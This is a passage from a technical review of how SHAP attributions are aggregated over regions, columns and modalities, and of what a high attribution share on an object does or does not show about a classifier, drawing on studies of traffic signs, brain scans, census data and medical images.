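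The study covers only eight scans, and the researchers call its trends preliminary. Its organ units also leave out tissue without an organ label, which therefore can't receive any attribution.

### Columns as players

Tables raise the same problem when one attribute takes up several columns. Software often uses one-hot encoding, which stores a category such as race as a set of yes-or-no columns, one for each group. SHAP then treats each column as a player. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) adds the columns' values to get a total for race. Like the sum of pixel values over a region, this total need not equal the value race would get as a single player. Splitting race into columns also lets SHAP combine a "yes" for White from the person whose prediction is being explained with a "yes" for Black from a reference record, a combination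 that never occurs in the data.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) avoids this by giving SHAP one player per attribute and converting the attributes to one-hot columns inside the model. The census data has 12 attributes, which become 106 columns after conversion. If each column had been a player, occupation alone would have received 15 separate values.

The way a feature is represented can change its importance even when the number of players stays the same. Hwang and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people in Virginia earned more than $50,000 a year. For one person, age was the most important feature. The researchers then sorted ages into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each age with the median for its range. The same model still predicted a low income, but age fell to fifth place.

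Retraining the model on grouped ages moved age by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking for some people. A shift that large is possible with only eight attributes because each one-hot column is ranked separately. When age had ranked first, it often dropped three to five places.

A company could use this to hide discrimination from an auditor who receives only the processed data. Hwang and colleagues used a search algorithm to choose age ranges that pushed age as far down the ranking as possible. At least 88% of the resulting explanations still added up to the class the model originally predicted. For a model that predicts public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category reduced the importance of race to nearly zero.

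Patel trained a random forest on US census records, froze it, and explained its predictions for 120 people before and after grouping their ages. With Kernel SHAP, putting a grouping step in front of the model is mathematically the same as leaving the model alone and grouping the ages of both the person and the reference records. This changes the input and the reference data but not the players. When he used three ranges of equal width, the grouping set the age of everybody under about 41 to 29.2, so a 40-year-old's explanation described the model's prediction for somebody much younger.

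Depending on the ranges, the typical change in age's SHAP value was 2.4 to 59 times as large as the change Patel found from simply rerunning SHAP. The predicted class changed for no more than 5.8% of people. For the typical person, the three most important features also stayed the same, which suggests that the fall from first to fifth place was an unusually strong case. But with the three equal ranges, age's share of the total absolute attribution typically moved by about five percentage points, a change that a reader who looks only at the top three features would miss.

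### Making regions the players

A researcher who already knows which regions matter can make them the players from the start. Feng and Nie (2025) did this with brain scans in *Brain2Text Decoding Model Reveals the Neural Mechanisms of Visual Semantic Processing*. Their model generates a caption for a photograph from the brain activity of a person looking at it. They divided the higher visual areas of the brain into nine regions and replaced each removed region with its average activity in the training data. They scored each coalition by how well the resulting caption matched the photograph. Nine regions form only 512 coalitions, few enough to calculate the Shapley values exactly.

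The MT+ complex (an area associated with motion), the ventral visual stream and the inferior parietal region contributed most. A second data set gave a broadly similar pattern. The MT+ complex contributed more for photographs of objects associated with motion, such as surfboards, than for photographs of other inanimate objects.

This design measures how much each region as a whole helps this model write an accurate caption. It doesn't show which part of a region helps, and Feng and Nie acknowledge the limited spatial detail. They chose nine regions partly because each additional region doubles the computation needed for an exact calculation.

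The values also describe the trained model, not the brain. A region may carry information that the model ignores or gets from elsewhere. The researchers found that the lower visual areas made a positive contribution in a model that used them, but a model trained without those areas wrote better captions, scoring 69.1 against 67.9. A positive SHAP value therefore doesn't mean that a region is worth including in a new model.

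Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, treats objects as the players. The method, PixelSHAP, is for models that answer questions about pictures in free text. Detection software finds and outlines the objects, and PixelSHAP covers different combinations of them and reruns the model on the same question. The payoff is the similarity in meaning between the new answer and the original one, so the method needs no access to the model's internals.

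To test it, Goldshmidt had GPT-4o write questions about photographs, each with one object that the answer should depend on. In explaining GPT-4o's own answers, PixelSHAP ranked that object first in 53–61% of cases, depending on how it covered objects. Always choosing the most central object would have been right 37% of the time. The best results came from covering an object with a rectangle while leaving its neighbours visible. Covering only the object's exact shape can leave a recognisable silhouette, as with the sunglasses described earlier, and a plain rectangle can hide other objects. The test measures agreement with GPT-4o's choice of the relevant object, which may not be the object that determined the answer.

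PixelSHAP shows which of the detected objects most affects the model's text output, but not which part of an object mattered. Its totals for groups of objects also depend on how the software divides the scene, since a crowd could be counted as one player or ten.

More seriously for region shares, the surroundings are never a player. Scenery and undetected objects stay visible in every coalition, including the "empty" one, so the starting payoff already includes any influence they have. In the invented traffic-sign picture, the classifier scored 0.20 with only the surroundings and 0.90 with the full picture. If the sign is the only detected object, its value is 0.70 and its share is 100%, however much the classifier relies on the road. Adding everything else in the picture as one more player brings the sign's share back to 81%.

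## How do region masks and formulas change a region's share?

After SHAP has produced a map, a researcher can change a region's share by changing the mask or the formula, without running the model again. For example, a map might have five equal-sized units. Two lie inside the region, with values of +6 and −2, and three lie outside it, with values of +3, +1 and −4. The table gives the region's share under four formulas, with this mask and with a wider one that also includes the +3 unit.

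| Formula | Original mask | Wider mask |
|---|---|---|
| Signed values inside, divided by signed values everywhere | 100% | 175% |
| Absolute values inside, divided by absolute values everywhere | 50% | 68.75% |
| Positive values inside, divided by positive values everywhere | 60% | 90% |
| Positive values inside, divided by absolute values everywhere | 37.5% | 56.25% |

### What each formula measures

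Of the four shares, only the signed share measures how much of the gap between the prediction and the reference prediction a region accounts for. By the efficiency property, this gap equals the sum of the five values, which is 4. The region's two values also add up to 4, so the region accounts for the whole gap. The surroundings contribute too, but their values of +3, +1 and −4 cancel. The wider mask takes in the +3 but not the −4 that offsets it, which raises the region's share to 175%. The formula breaks down when the total is close to zero. If the −4 were −7.9, the total would be 0.1 and the original region's share would be 4,000%.

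With absolute values, a region's share is the fraction of all attribution, for or against the class, that falls in the region. This share always lies between 0% and 100%, and it suits a researcher who wants to know whether the model responds to a region at all. But the denominator of 16 no longer corresponds to anything in the model's output, since the prediction is only 4 above the reference.

The positive-only share measures how much of the evidence for the class lies in the region. It ignores evidence against the class, so it depends on which class the researcher explains. In a two-class problem, explaining the probability of the other class reverses the sign of every SHAP value. With the same classifier, the signed and absolute shares then stay at 100% and 50%, but the positive-only share drops from 60% to 33%, because the region now holds 2 of the 6 positive points.

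Dividing the sum of the positive values inside the region by the sum of the absolute values across the whole map gives the fraction of all attribution that is support from the region. This share can't reach 100% if the map has any negative values. On this map, even a mask over the whole picture would get only 62.5%. A low share may mean that the support lies elsewhere or that the map has many negative values. The traffic-sign study's 0.8021 is a positive-only share, so readers can't compare it with shares that have absolute values in the denominator.

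Some scores with similar names measure something other than a region's share of attribution. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) lists several scores for attribution maps that use a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around the object. One of them, the "positive percentage", divides the sum of the positive values inside the box by the sum of the absolute values inside the same box. For the five-unit region, it is 6/8, or 75%. It would still be 75% if every value outside the box were a hundred times larger, so it can't show whether a model relies on the surroundings.

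### Noise counts as attribution when the signs go

SHAP values estimated from a sample of coalitions contain errors, and an absolute value turns every error into attribution. Suppose that on a 7-by-7 grid one block has a true value of 1 and the other 48 have a true value of zero. The estimates for those 48 blocks have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Ignoring its sign, such an error has an average size of $0.05\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.04. If we use the expected sum of the errors in the denominator, the important block's absolute share is

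$$\frac{1}{1+48\times0.05\sqrt{2/\pi}}\approx34\%.$$

The true share is 100%. Each of the 48 errors is small next to the one real value, but in a sum of absolute values they add up because none can cancel. Using only positive values leaves out about half of the errors and gives a share of 51%. In a signed sum, the errors cancel on average, and the share in this example stays at 100% if the software forces the total to be correct, as Kernel SHAP does.

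Noise can also give an irrelevant region a nonzero share. A region made up of 12 of the 48 irrelevant blocks has a true share of zero but an absolute share of about 16%. As noise comes to dominate a map, every region's absolute share approaches the fraction of blocks it contains.

Averaging over thousands of pictures doesn't fix this, because the absolute values push the share in the same direction each time. Sampling more coalitions helps, but slowly. If the errors shrink with the square root of the number of coalitions, raising the important block's share from 34% to 51% takes four times as many, and raising it from 34% to 90% takes about 300 times as many. A researcher who has several independent maps of the same picture should average them before taking absolute values. Two classifiers that rely equally on the surroundings can have different absolute shares if one was explained with fewer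 coalitions.

### When the two sides have different numbers of units

The same formula can divide attribution between two kinds of input. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, wanted to know how far models that take both a picture and a text rely on each. They compute Shapley values for the pieces of text (tokens) and for patches of the image together, then add up the absolute values on each side:

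$$\text{text share}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|+\sum_{j\in\text{image}}|\phi_j|}.$$

If every unit had the same absolute value, the text share would be the fraction of units that are text. With 16 tokens, it would be 50% for 16 patches and about 25% for 49. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore cut the image into more and smaller patches when the text is longer. Most of their samples have 16 patches, and they compare the results with 50%.

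Matching the counts makes 50% a reasonable neutral level, but the share still depends on the units. Suppose the text has a single value of +1 and the image has a single patch with a value of +1, so the text share is 50%. If cutting the patch in two gives values of +3 and −2, their sum is still 1, but their absolute values add up to 5 and the text share falls to 17%. Since the length of the caption sets the size of the patches, the same photograph can also be divided into different patches when its caption is longer or shorter. Text and images also have different fills, with a special mask token for text and zeros for image patches.

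Parcalabescu and Frank tested six models on whether a caption matches a picture. On a benchmark that includes captions with one word or phrase changed, the average text share for the correct captions was 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and between 56.0% and 62.4% for four versions of ALBEF. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether such models rely more on text or on images, and Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that it depends on the model.

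A model's text share also varies with the input. On MSCOCO photographs, LXMERT's text share was 35.5% with the correct captions and 62.8% with random ones. This 27-point difference is larger than the gap between any two models' averages on the benchmark. Calling LXMERT a visual model therefore describes only how it behaves with correct captions.

A share also doesn't show how large the total is. One version of ALBEF, adapted for answering questions, accepted practically every MSCOCO caption, right or wrong, yet had text shares of 64.1% and 62.8%. Those shares describe how SHAP divides the changes in the model's score, but the changes were of little use for telling right captions from wrong ones. Publishing the denominator with the share would at least show whether there was much to divide.

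For $p$ tokens and patches, the method samples $2p+1$ coalitions, or about 81 for a typical MSCOCO caption and picture. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that errors from this small sample average out over a data set. That is true of signed values but not necessarily of absolute ones. If there are about as many tokens as patches, with similar errors, noise pulls the text share towards 50%, which they interpret as balance. They say that the number of coalitions has very little effect at the level of a data set, which suggests that this pull is weak. Their other argument for averaging shares, the additivity of Shapley values, doesn't apply either, because neither absolute values nor ratios are additive, though the average can still be a useful summary.

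### How much would a region get by its size alone?

If a map has the same positive value everywhere, a region's share equals the fraction of the picture it covers. A share of 50% is therefore five times this uniform level for a region covering 10% of the picture, but below it for a region covering 60%.

Dividing the share by the area shows this, but the ratio's maximum depends on the region's size. With nonnegative values, the maximum is 10 for the smaller region and 1.67 for the larger one. Dividing the average value per pixel inside the region by the average outside avoids this limit. The result is 9 for the smaller region and 0.67 for the larger one, but this ratio has no maximum and is undefined when no attribution lies outside the region. *Learning to Evaluate Performance of Multi-modal Semantic Localization* (2022), which scores attention maps rather than SHAP maps, addresses both problems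 by adding a term for size and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) states the share of attribution that a region's area alone would produce. The researchers looked for shortcuts, which are clues that predict the right answer in the training data but fail elsewhere. In the Waterbirds data set, the task is to tell land birds from water birds, and the researchers had pasted 98% of the training birds onto the matching kind of scenery. In the CheXpert data set, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and the training data tied the diagnosis to the patient's sex in 90% of cases.

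For each data set, the researchers trained the model under audit, a reference model on balanced data, and a model that predicts the scenery or the patient's sex. They ranked the cells of each model's attribution map. A cell counted towards the "task" map where the audited model's ranking agreed with the reference model's after they removed what the scenery or sex model explains. It counted towards the "shortcut" map where the audited model's ranking agreed with the scenery or sex model's after they removed what the reference model explains. They then took the top 10% of cells in each map and measured how much these overlapped with outlines of the birds or lungs.

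| Region | Area of the picture | Overlap of task map | Overlap of shortcut map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 13.4% | 57.5% | 7.9% |
| Lungs | 24.1% | 39.3% | 10.0% |

Relative to area, the shortcut map has less attribution on the lungs (0.4 times the uniform level) than on the birds (0.6 times), although without the area column the lungs would seem to have slightly more. The task map has 4.3 times the uniform level on the birds and 1.6 times on the lungs. When Achara and colleagues sorted the pictures into eight groups with similar maps, the overlap between shortcut and region was lower in every group than in the map for the whole data set.

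These overlaps differ from region shares because they count cells, so a cell just inside the top 10% counts as much as the strongest one. For example, the bird might cover 13 of a map's 100 cells. If the ten strongest cells each have a value of 2 and all lie on the bird, and the other 90 each have a value of 1, the overlap is 100% but the bird's share of the total value is 21%. The audit's maps also come from AttnLRP, a method that passes a transformer's prediction back through its layers, and the table uses one network per data set.

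The researchers averaged both the maps and the outlines over many pictures before comparing them. A cell near the centre may contain a bird in only some of those pictures, so even maps that always picked out the bird could score well below 100%. In the X-rays, fluid around the lungs may lie partly outside the lung outline, in which case some evidence for the right diagnosis would count as lying elsewhere.

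Area can also be too lenient a benchmark. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so a map that favours the centre for any reason will beat the uniform level. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) note in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that always pointing to the centre does well on a common test of whether a map's strongest pixel lies on the object.

### Where does the region end?

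Many data sets come with bounding boxes instead of outlines, and a box includes some of the surroundings. A round sign fills 79% of the smallest square around it, and a triangular sign fills half of its box. On a uniform map, using the box instead of the outline would therefore double the triangular sign's share. If a researcher used boxes to compare triangular warning signs with round speed limit signs, the difference in their shares would depend on the signs' shapes as well as on any difference in what the classifier uses.

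The researcher also has to decide which objects belong to the region. Arras and colleagues used questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. For questions about a single object, they used one mask for that object and another for all the objects in the scene. Harder questions have no single correct mask. In one example, answering the question requires finding a small brown sphere and then the other objects of the same size. The narrowest mask covers only the sphere. The next adds the other small objects, the third adds every shiny object considered in an intermediate step, and the widest covers all the objects.

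The researchers convert each map to nonnegative values, so a region's share can only stay the same or rise as the mask grows. A signed share can also fall, so a researcher who checks one with a slightly larger mask can't tell in advance which way it will move. In the five-unit example, adding the +3 unit to the mask raises the signed share from 100% to 175%, and then adding the −4 unit lowers it to 75%.

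When the players are single input numbers, each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue, and the analyst must choose how to combine them. If the values are +3, −2 and −1, the pixel counts as 0 when they are added and as 6 when their absolute values are added. Arras and colleagues found no consensus on how to combine the three, so they tried ten ways and reported the best result for each explanation method and each measure. They were comparing methods, which did not include SHAP, and this selection shows each one at its best. In an audit of a classifier, the same selection would bias the object's share upwards. The traffic-sign study treats whole patches as players, so it has no separate colour values to combine.

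Patches also cause a boundary problem, because a region's outline rarely follows their edges. Suppose a patch has a value of 0.20 and the sign covers 60% of it. Spreading the value evenly over the patch's pixels gives the sign 0.12, while assigning the whole patch to the side that covers more of it gives the sign 0.20. SHAP values don't justify one method over the other, because they aren't computed for parts of a patch.

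Even when a mask outlines an object perfectly, it is debatable whether the pixels just outside the edge should count as part of the region. A classifier may recognise a sign by the contrast between its rim and the sky, which depends on pixels on both sides of the edge. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, extend every mask outwards by two pixels, because attribution maps often peak at edges and their software tends to draw masks too tight. This adds 8% to the area of a square region 100 pixels wide, but nearly doubles the area of one 10 pixels wide, such as a dog's eye in a small photograph. It therefore makes sense to report a small object's share at several margins.

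### Sum or mean?

Hinns and Martens use these masks to build Segment Attribution Tables. Segmentation software outlines named parts of each picture, such as eyes, mane and stripes, and the table lists the mean attribution per pixel in each part. A reader can then rank the parts and compare them across pictures, even when they appear in different places.

The sum of a region's attribution shows how much of the prediction SHAP credits to that region, while the mean shows how much credit it receives per pixel. Suppose a sign covers 10% of a picture and receives 40 points of attribution, while the road covers 60% and receives 50. The road has the larger share, but the sign has almost five times as much attribution per pixel. A small watermark can easily have the highest mean while accounting for little of the total.

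When an attribution method gives negative values, Hinns and Martens average first and then take the absolute value, so opposing values within a part cancel. In the five-unit example, the region has a mean of 2 and the surroundings a mean of 0. Taking absolute values first would give 4 and 2.67. They chose their order to favour parts whose pixel values agree, and it also reduces the influence of noise. However, a part with strong positive and negative effects can score close to zero. The ranking also depends on whether the surroundings are treated as one part or several. If the three outside units were sky, road and a house, they would score 3, 1 and 4, and the sky and house would outrank the region.

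They tested the tables on photographs of horses and zebras. They put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra training pictures, varied the proportion of zebra pictures that had it, and trained a separate network for each proportion. They explained each network's predictions on zebra test pictures that all had the watermark. The part ranked 1 has the highest mean attribution among up to 12 parts.

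| Zebra training pictures with a watermark | Average rank of the watermark |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 |
| 10% | 9.7 |
| 15% | 5.0 |
| 20% | 3.9 |
| 25% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 |

The watermark stood out from about 15%, when its effect on accuracy was still small. Even at 25%, accuracy on test pictures with and without watermarks differed by only 3.6 percentage points. When every zebra in the training data had a watermark, the gap was 50 points, because the network called every picture without one a horse.

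This is good evidence that a regional summary can reveal a shortcut before accuracy does. The comparison is convincing because the masks, formula and test pictures stay the same while the training data changes, so the 9.5 from the network trained without watermarks is a natural reference level. But the maps come from LRP-Z, another method that passes the prediction back through the network, not from SHAP. The 15% threshold also depends on one small experiment, and the researchers had put "watermark" on the list of parts for the software to find. An auditor who didn't suspect a watermark might have left it off.

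### Averaging over pictures

A study usually reports one figure for a collection of pictures. As with several references, averaging the shares gives a different answer from dividing the totals. If SHAP credits the sign with 8 of 10 points in one picture and 0.1 of 1 point in another, the mean share is 45%, but the ratio of totals is 74%. The mean describes a typical picture, even if some pictures had hardly anything to explain, while the ratio of totals describes where the credit goes overall.

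Ratios of the object's attribution to that of its surroundings are harder to average than shares. If the object has four times as much attribution as the surroundings in one picture and a quarter as much in another, the mean ratio is 2.1, which makes the object look about twice as important. The inverse ratios also average 2.1, which makes the surroundings look about twice as important. The object's shares in the two pictures are 80% and 20%, which average 50%, and so do the surroundings' shares.

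Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2024) use a ratio of this kind in *Learning to Detour* to test a training method meant to stop classifiers from relying on scenery. They calculate it for each picture and average the results over five common pairings, such as sheep with grass and boats with water. Their text defines the ratio as surroundings over object, but their formula puts the object on top, which fits their statement that higher is better. They also report the surroundings' share of all attribution. Their method had the highest ratio and the lowest surroundings share for all five pairings.

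For a single picture, though, either figure determines the other, so their agreement adds little evidence. Both use signed values from a method called Integrated Gradients. If the object has +5 and the surroundings −1, the ratio is −5. This would lower the average and make the classifier seem to rely heavily on the surroundings, even though all the support for the class came from the object. One picture with a surroundings total close to zero may also affect the average more than hundreds of others.

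A region's average rank also depends on how one treats pictures that lack the region. Hinns and Martens either average over only the pictures in which the software found the part or count the part as last wherever it was missing. In 100 photographs of Chihuahuas, the software found teeth in 26. Their average rank was 2.7 in those photographs, close to the 2.2 for eyes, but 7.8 over all 100. A single average can't show both that teeth rank high in the maps when visible and that they are seldom visible.

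## What does a high share on the object show about a model?

People commonly take a high share on the object as a sign that a classifier is sound and that its clues will still hold where it is used. They take a low share as a sign that it relies on misleading clues in the surroundings. Recent papers still reason this way. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) compares heatmaps for a photograph of a car. The heatmap from the paper's own method concentrates on the car, while those from other methods spread over sky, smoke or vegetation, and the paper presents the tighter focus as support for a better prediction. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) uses object outlines during training to steer attribution towards the object, then scores the networks on accuracy and on whether the attribution lands on the object.

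### Six data sets with controlled scenery

Testing this inference requires classifiers whose training data differ only in how much the surroundings reveal about the class. Sielemann and colleagues generated such data with the rendering software from *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025), whose pictures had proved fairly realistic in cross-tests with real photographs. In three of their six data sets, each traffic sign stands where German traffic rules make it most likely, such as a wildlife warning on a country road or a warning about children in a town. In the other three, the software picks the scenery at random. The three sets of each kind differ in how much the camera angle varies. Every set has 82 classes, with 500 training and 600 test pictures per class.

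The researchers trained three networks on each set: the older ResNet50 and two sizes of a modern design, ConvNeXt-Small and ConvNeXt-Tiny. They ran Kernel SHAP on 16,400 frontal test pictures with matching scenery, using the zero baseline, 1,000 sampled coalitions and 7-by-7 grid described earlier. They also ran Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from a late layer of the network. The last two columns below give the share on the sign after training on random scenery minus the share after training on matching scenery, in percentage points.

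| Network | Camera variation in training | SHAP share, random scenery | SHAP share, matching scenery | SHAP difference | Grad-CAM difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | None | 65.89% | 63.33% | +2.56 | −4.07 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | Medium | 65.36% | 63.26% | +2.10 | +3.88 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | High | 64.37% | 63.87% | +0.50 | +5.00 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | None | 63.65% | 61.91% | +1.74 | +12.84 |
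| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Medium | 63.64% | 62.47% | +1.17 | +11.54 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | High | 64.26% | 62.88% | +1.38 | +7.74 |
| ResNet50 | None | 74.18% | 73.12% | +1.06 | +1.43 |
| ResNet50 | Medium | 73.62% | 73.03% | +0.59 | −0.56 |
| ResNet50 | High | 73.74% | 74.05% | −0.31 | +0.38 |

Training on random scenery raised the sign's SHAP share in eight of nine comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.6 points. The common inference predicts an increase. If scenery had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, the share would rise in eight or more of the nine about 2% of the time.

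The effect of scenery is small, however, compared with the differences between networks. ResNet50's shares are all above 73%, and the two ConvNeXts' are all below 66%. An auditor who required a share of at least 70% would pass every ResNet50 and reject every ConvNeXt, whatever scenery they had trained on. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that the share falls as networks get larger, but ConvNeXt-Small has a higher SHAP share than the smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny on all six training sets.

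The sign's shape also affects the share more than the scenery does. For ConvNeXt-Small trained on frontal pictures with random scenery, the average share was 62% for triangular signs, 67% for round ones and 74% for rectangular ones. The overall average implies that the seven signs of other shapes averaged only about 47%. If the signs fit into squares of similar size, triangles cover the least of the picture and rectangles the most, so area alone could explain the order of these three shapes.

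Sielemann and colleagues then trained each network on signs of a single shape. The share on the sign was 2.7 to 8.0 points higher than in the network trained on all 82 classes, a larger rise than random scenery produced in any comparison. They suggest that a network trained to distinguish several shapes uses the contrast between the sign's edge and its surroundings, which would lower the sign's share without being a fault. But the single-shape networks also had 25 classes instead of 82 and 12,500 training pictures instead of 41,000. Training on 25 classes of mixed shapes would show how much of the rise comes from shape.

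### When using the scenery helps

A lower share on the sign did not mean worse results. The table shows ConvNeXt-Small after 100 rounds of training on frontal pictures, with accuracy averaged over three training runs.

| Training scenery | SHAP share on the sign | Accuracy on random scenery | Accuracy on matching scenery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.89% | 99.83% | 99.88% |
| Matching | 63.33% | 99.80% | 99.89% |

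The network with the lower share is slightly better when signs are in their usual places, as they mostly are on real roads, and slightly worse when they aren't. The better choice depends on where people will use the network, and the share contains no information about that.

The gains are tiny but consistent; 0.01 percentage points is about five of the 49,200 test pictures. Across all networks and camera settings, training on matching scenery gave better results on matching scenery, with a p-value of 0.0001. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests, because the test treats 54 pairs of results as independent although each training run appears twice, once in its best version and once in its final one.

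Sielemann and colleagues also infer from ResNet50's small differences in share that it can't get many useful clues from the scenery. The accuracy figures don't support this. After 100 rounds, training on matching scenery had improved ResNet50's accuracy on such scenery by 0.02 to 0.04 points. At each camera setting, this gain was at least as large as that of either ConvNeXt. The largest gain came with high camera variation, where the SHAP shares suggested the opposite. The differences are so small that the ranking could be chance, but the shares do not predict which network benefits from scenery.

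None of the networks failed badly, and every average accuracy was above 99%, because the signs alone almost always determine the class and the scenery can only narrow down the options. The experiment shows that a classifier that works well can have a lower share. It doesn't measure how far the share would fall in a classifier that fails when the scenery changes, which is the case auditors worry about most.

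Studies of other kinds of heatmap suggest that a focus on the object is also a poor guide to whether a single prediction is right. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) found that training with captions reduced activation in the surroundings, but it did so for both correct and incorrect predictions. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) examined a network that estimates heart rate from slight colour changes in video of skin. Even among clips with accurate estimates, the share of attention on skin varied widely.

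### How firm are differences of one or two points?

Sielemann and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of at most ±0.35 points for the SHAP shares in the first table. These intervals show how much the average might change with other test pictures, but not with other explanation settings or another trained network. The researchers repeated training only for the accuracy results, so each share in the table comes from one network. Eight comparisons agree, so training randomness is unlikely to explain the overall direction, but the size of any single difference is uncertain.

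The baseline is a larger source of uncertainty. Both networks in a comparison use the same zeros, but networks trained on different scenery may react differently to blanked-out blocks, so the resulting errors may not cancel when their shares are compared. In the invented traffic-sign picture, changing the fill moved the share by 12 points. The reported comparisons never vary the baseline, so we don't know whether their differences of 0.5 to 2.6 points would hold with a different one.

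It is also unclear which of the paper's two denominators, all absolute values or only the positive ones, produced the averages. Suppose that for two networks SHAP gives +8 to the sign and +2 to the surroundings, but the negative values total −1 for one network and −2 for the other. The positive-only share is 80% for both. With absolute values in the denominator, the shares are 73% and 67%. That gap is more than twice as large as any in the SHAP column, even though the two networks have the same positive values.

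The researchers repeated their comparison of sign shapes on grids of 14 by 14 and 28 by 28 blocks. The shares fell, but the order of the shapes stayed the same. The coarse grid therefore can't be the only cause of the order, but the signs' areas could still explain it. If the researchers kept the limit of 1,000 coalitions for the 784 blocks of the finest grid, the estimates would be very noisy, and noise moves a positive-only share towards the fraction of the picture that the sign covers. That would lower high shares but preserve an order that follows area.

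The Grad-CAM difference was in the expected direction in seven of nine comparisons. One of the two reversals was for ConvNeXt-Small trained on frontal pictures, where the SHAP difference was largest. For the same two networks and pictures, SHAP puts more attribution on the sign in the network trained on random scenery, while Grad-CAM puts more on it in the network trained on matching scenery.

Such conflicts are possible because each position in a late layer can contain information from elsewhere in the picture. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) found that covering the object lowered vision transformers' activation in the surroundings by more than 52 points, so activation there may partly reflect the object. Features at the object's position can also carry information from the surroundings. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) found that the misleading attribute could be predicted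 from those features in image-segmentation networks trained on strongly correlated data. Kernel SHAP avoids this problem because it removes parts of the picture itself, but its results depend on what fills the removed parts.

A direct test can also find differences that heatmaps miss. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) compared how much accuracy networks lost when random noise was added to the object or to its surroundings. All the networks were more than 90% accurate on clean pictures. Adversarial training, which makes networks resistant to small deliberate changes in the input, left ResNets relatively more sensitive to the surroundings than standard training did. The researchers report that heatmaps alone did not capture the trends in the noise tests.

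### Turning shares into pass-or-fail tests

People may accept an explanation because it shows what they hoped to see. To guard against this, *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) asks researchers to state a hypothesis that each explanation either meets or fails. One of the paper's hypotheses is that at least 10% of the attribution lies on the target object if the prediction is correct.

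With a cutoff of 10%, shares of 11% and 90% both pass, so the method adds two measures. Researchers pick a reference picture that meets the hypothesis and find the median difference between its share and those of the other pictures. They also use the AUC to measure how well this difference separates passes from failures, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. If the hypothesis sets only a minimum share, a high AUC is almost guaranteed and provides little information about the model. For example, with a 10% cutoff and a reference share of 30%, every failing picture differs from the reference by more than 20 percentage points, while every picture with a share between 10% and 50% is within 20 points of it.

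The paper's text also differs from its printed formula. The text describes adding absolute SHAP values, but the formula adds signed ones. If an object has values of +3 and −2 and the surroundings have +11, the object's share is 31% with absolute values and 8% with signed values, so the choice determines whether the picture passes the 10% test. The appendix describes absolute values again, so the researchers probably used those. They do not state the reference data or the fill for their image experiments.

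One experiment used computer-generated pictures of four to nine rectangles, one of them red. A network had to decide whether the red one was big or small compared with the rest, and it was right 91.5% of the time. The correct answer depends only on the areas of the red, largest and smallest rectangles. These three together tended to receive less than half of the attribution. From this, Cinà and colleagues conclude that the results "prove" the network relies on spurious correlations.

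Even when a classifier is perfect, SHAP can give credit to shapes other than the one being classified. In the data, a shape is big if its area exceeds $\text{Max}-k(\text{Max}-\text{Min})$, where Max and Min are the largest and smallest areas in the picture and $k$ averages 0.29. Take a red shape of area 50 and others of 100, 90 and 10. With $k=0.29$, the cutoff is 73.9, so the red shape is small. If SHAP removes the largest shape, the cutoff drops to 66.8 and the red shape is still small. If it removes both large shapes, the cutoff drops to 38.4 and the red shape becomes big. Either large shape is therefore enough for the answer "small". If the other two shapes always stay visible, each large shape gets half of the credit, even though the one of area 90 doesn't affect the cutoff in the full picture.

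In another experiment, a network decided whether a photograph contained a vehicle. The researchers' figures seem to contradict their conclusion that the network focuses on the objects and that "the context plays no role". The median difference was about 45 points both when the reference picture had a share of at least 90% and when it had less than 10%. Both results put the typical share at roughly one half, so about half of the absolute attribution lay outside the objects' boxes. To judge whether 50% is high, one would also need to know how much of the pictures those boxes covered.

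Their experiment with text is more convincing, because they knew the fault in advance. They trained one model to answer questions about passages where the answer was always in the first sentence, and another on passages with answers spread throughout. On ordinary passages, the first sentence usually received 50% or more of the attribution in the faulty model and 10–20% in the other. When the answer was in the first sentence and both models got it right, that sentence's share was around 50% in both. A high share can therefore come from a shortcut or from correct reading, and the two can be distinguished only by checking where the answer is.

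### The right region for the wrong reason

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) compared SHAP maps with a more direct test in *Mask of truth*, an earlier study of medical images. They trained networks on full images, on images without the medically relevant region, and on images of that region alone, then tested each network on every version.

For chest X-rays, the networks trained on full images did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible, for all five conditions. Networks trained and tested on images with the whole rectangle around the lungs removed still had an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia. A radiology resident looking at images without the relevant region found only 2 of 35 conditions. This is strong evidence that the images contain clues outside the lungs that doctors don't normally use.

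It is weaker evidence about how much the networks rely on those clues in a full image. A picture of lungs on a blank background looks less like a full X-ray than does an X-ray with the lungs cut out, which may explain part of the drop. Some clues outside the lung outline are also legitimate. For example, an enlarged heart, one of the five conditions, lies largely between the lungs.

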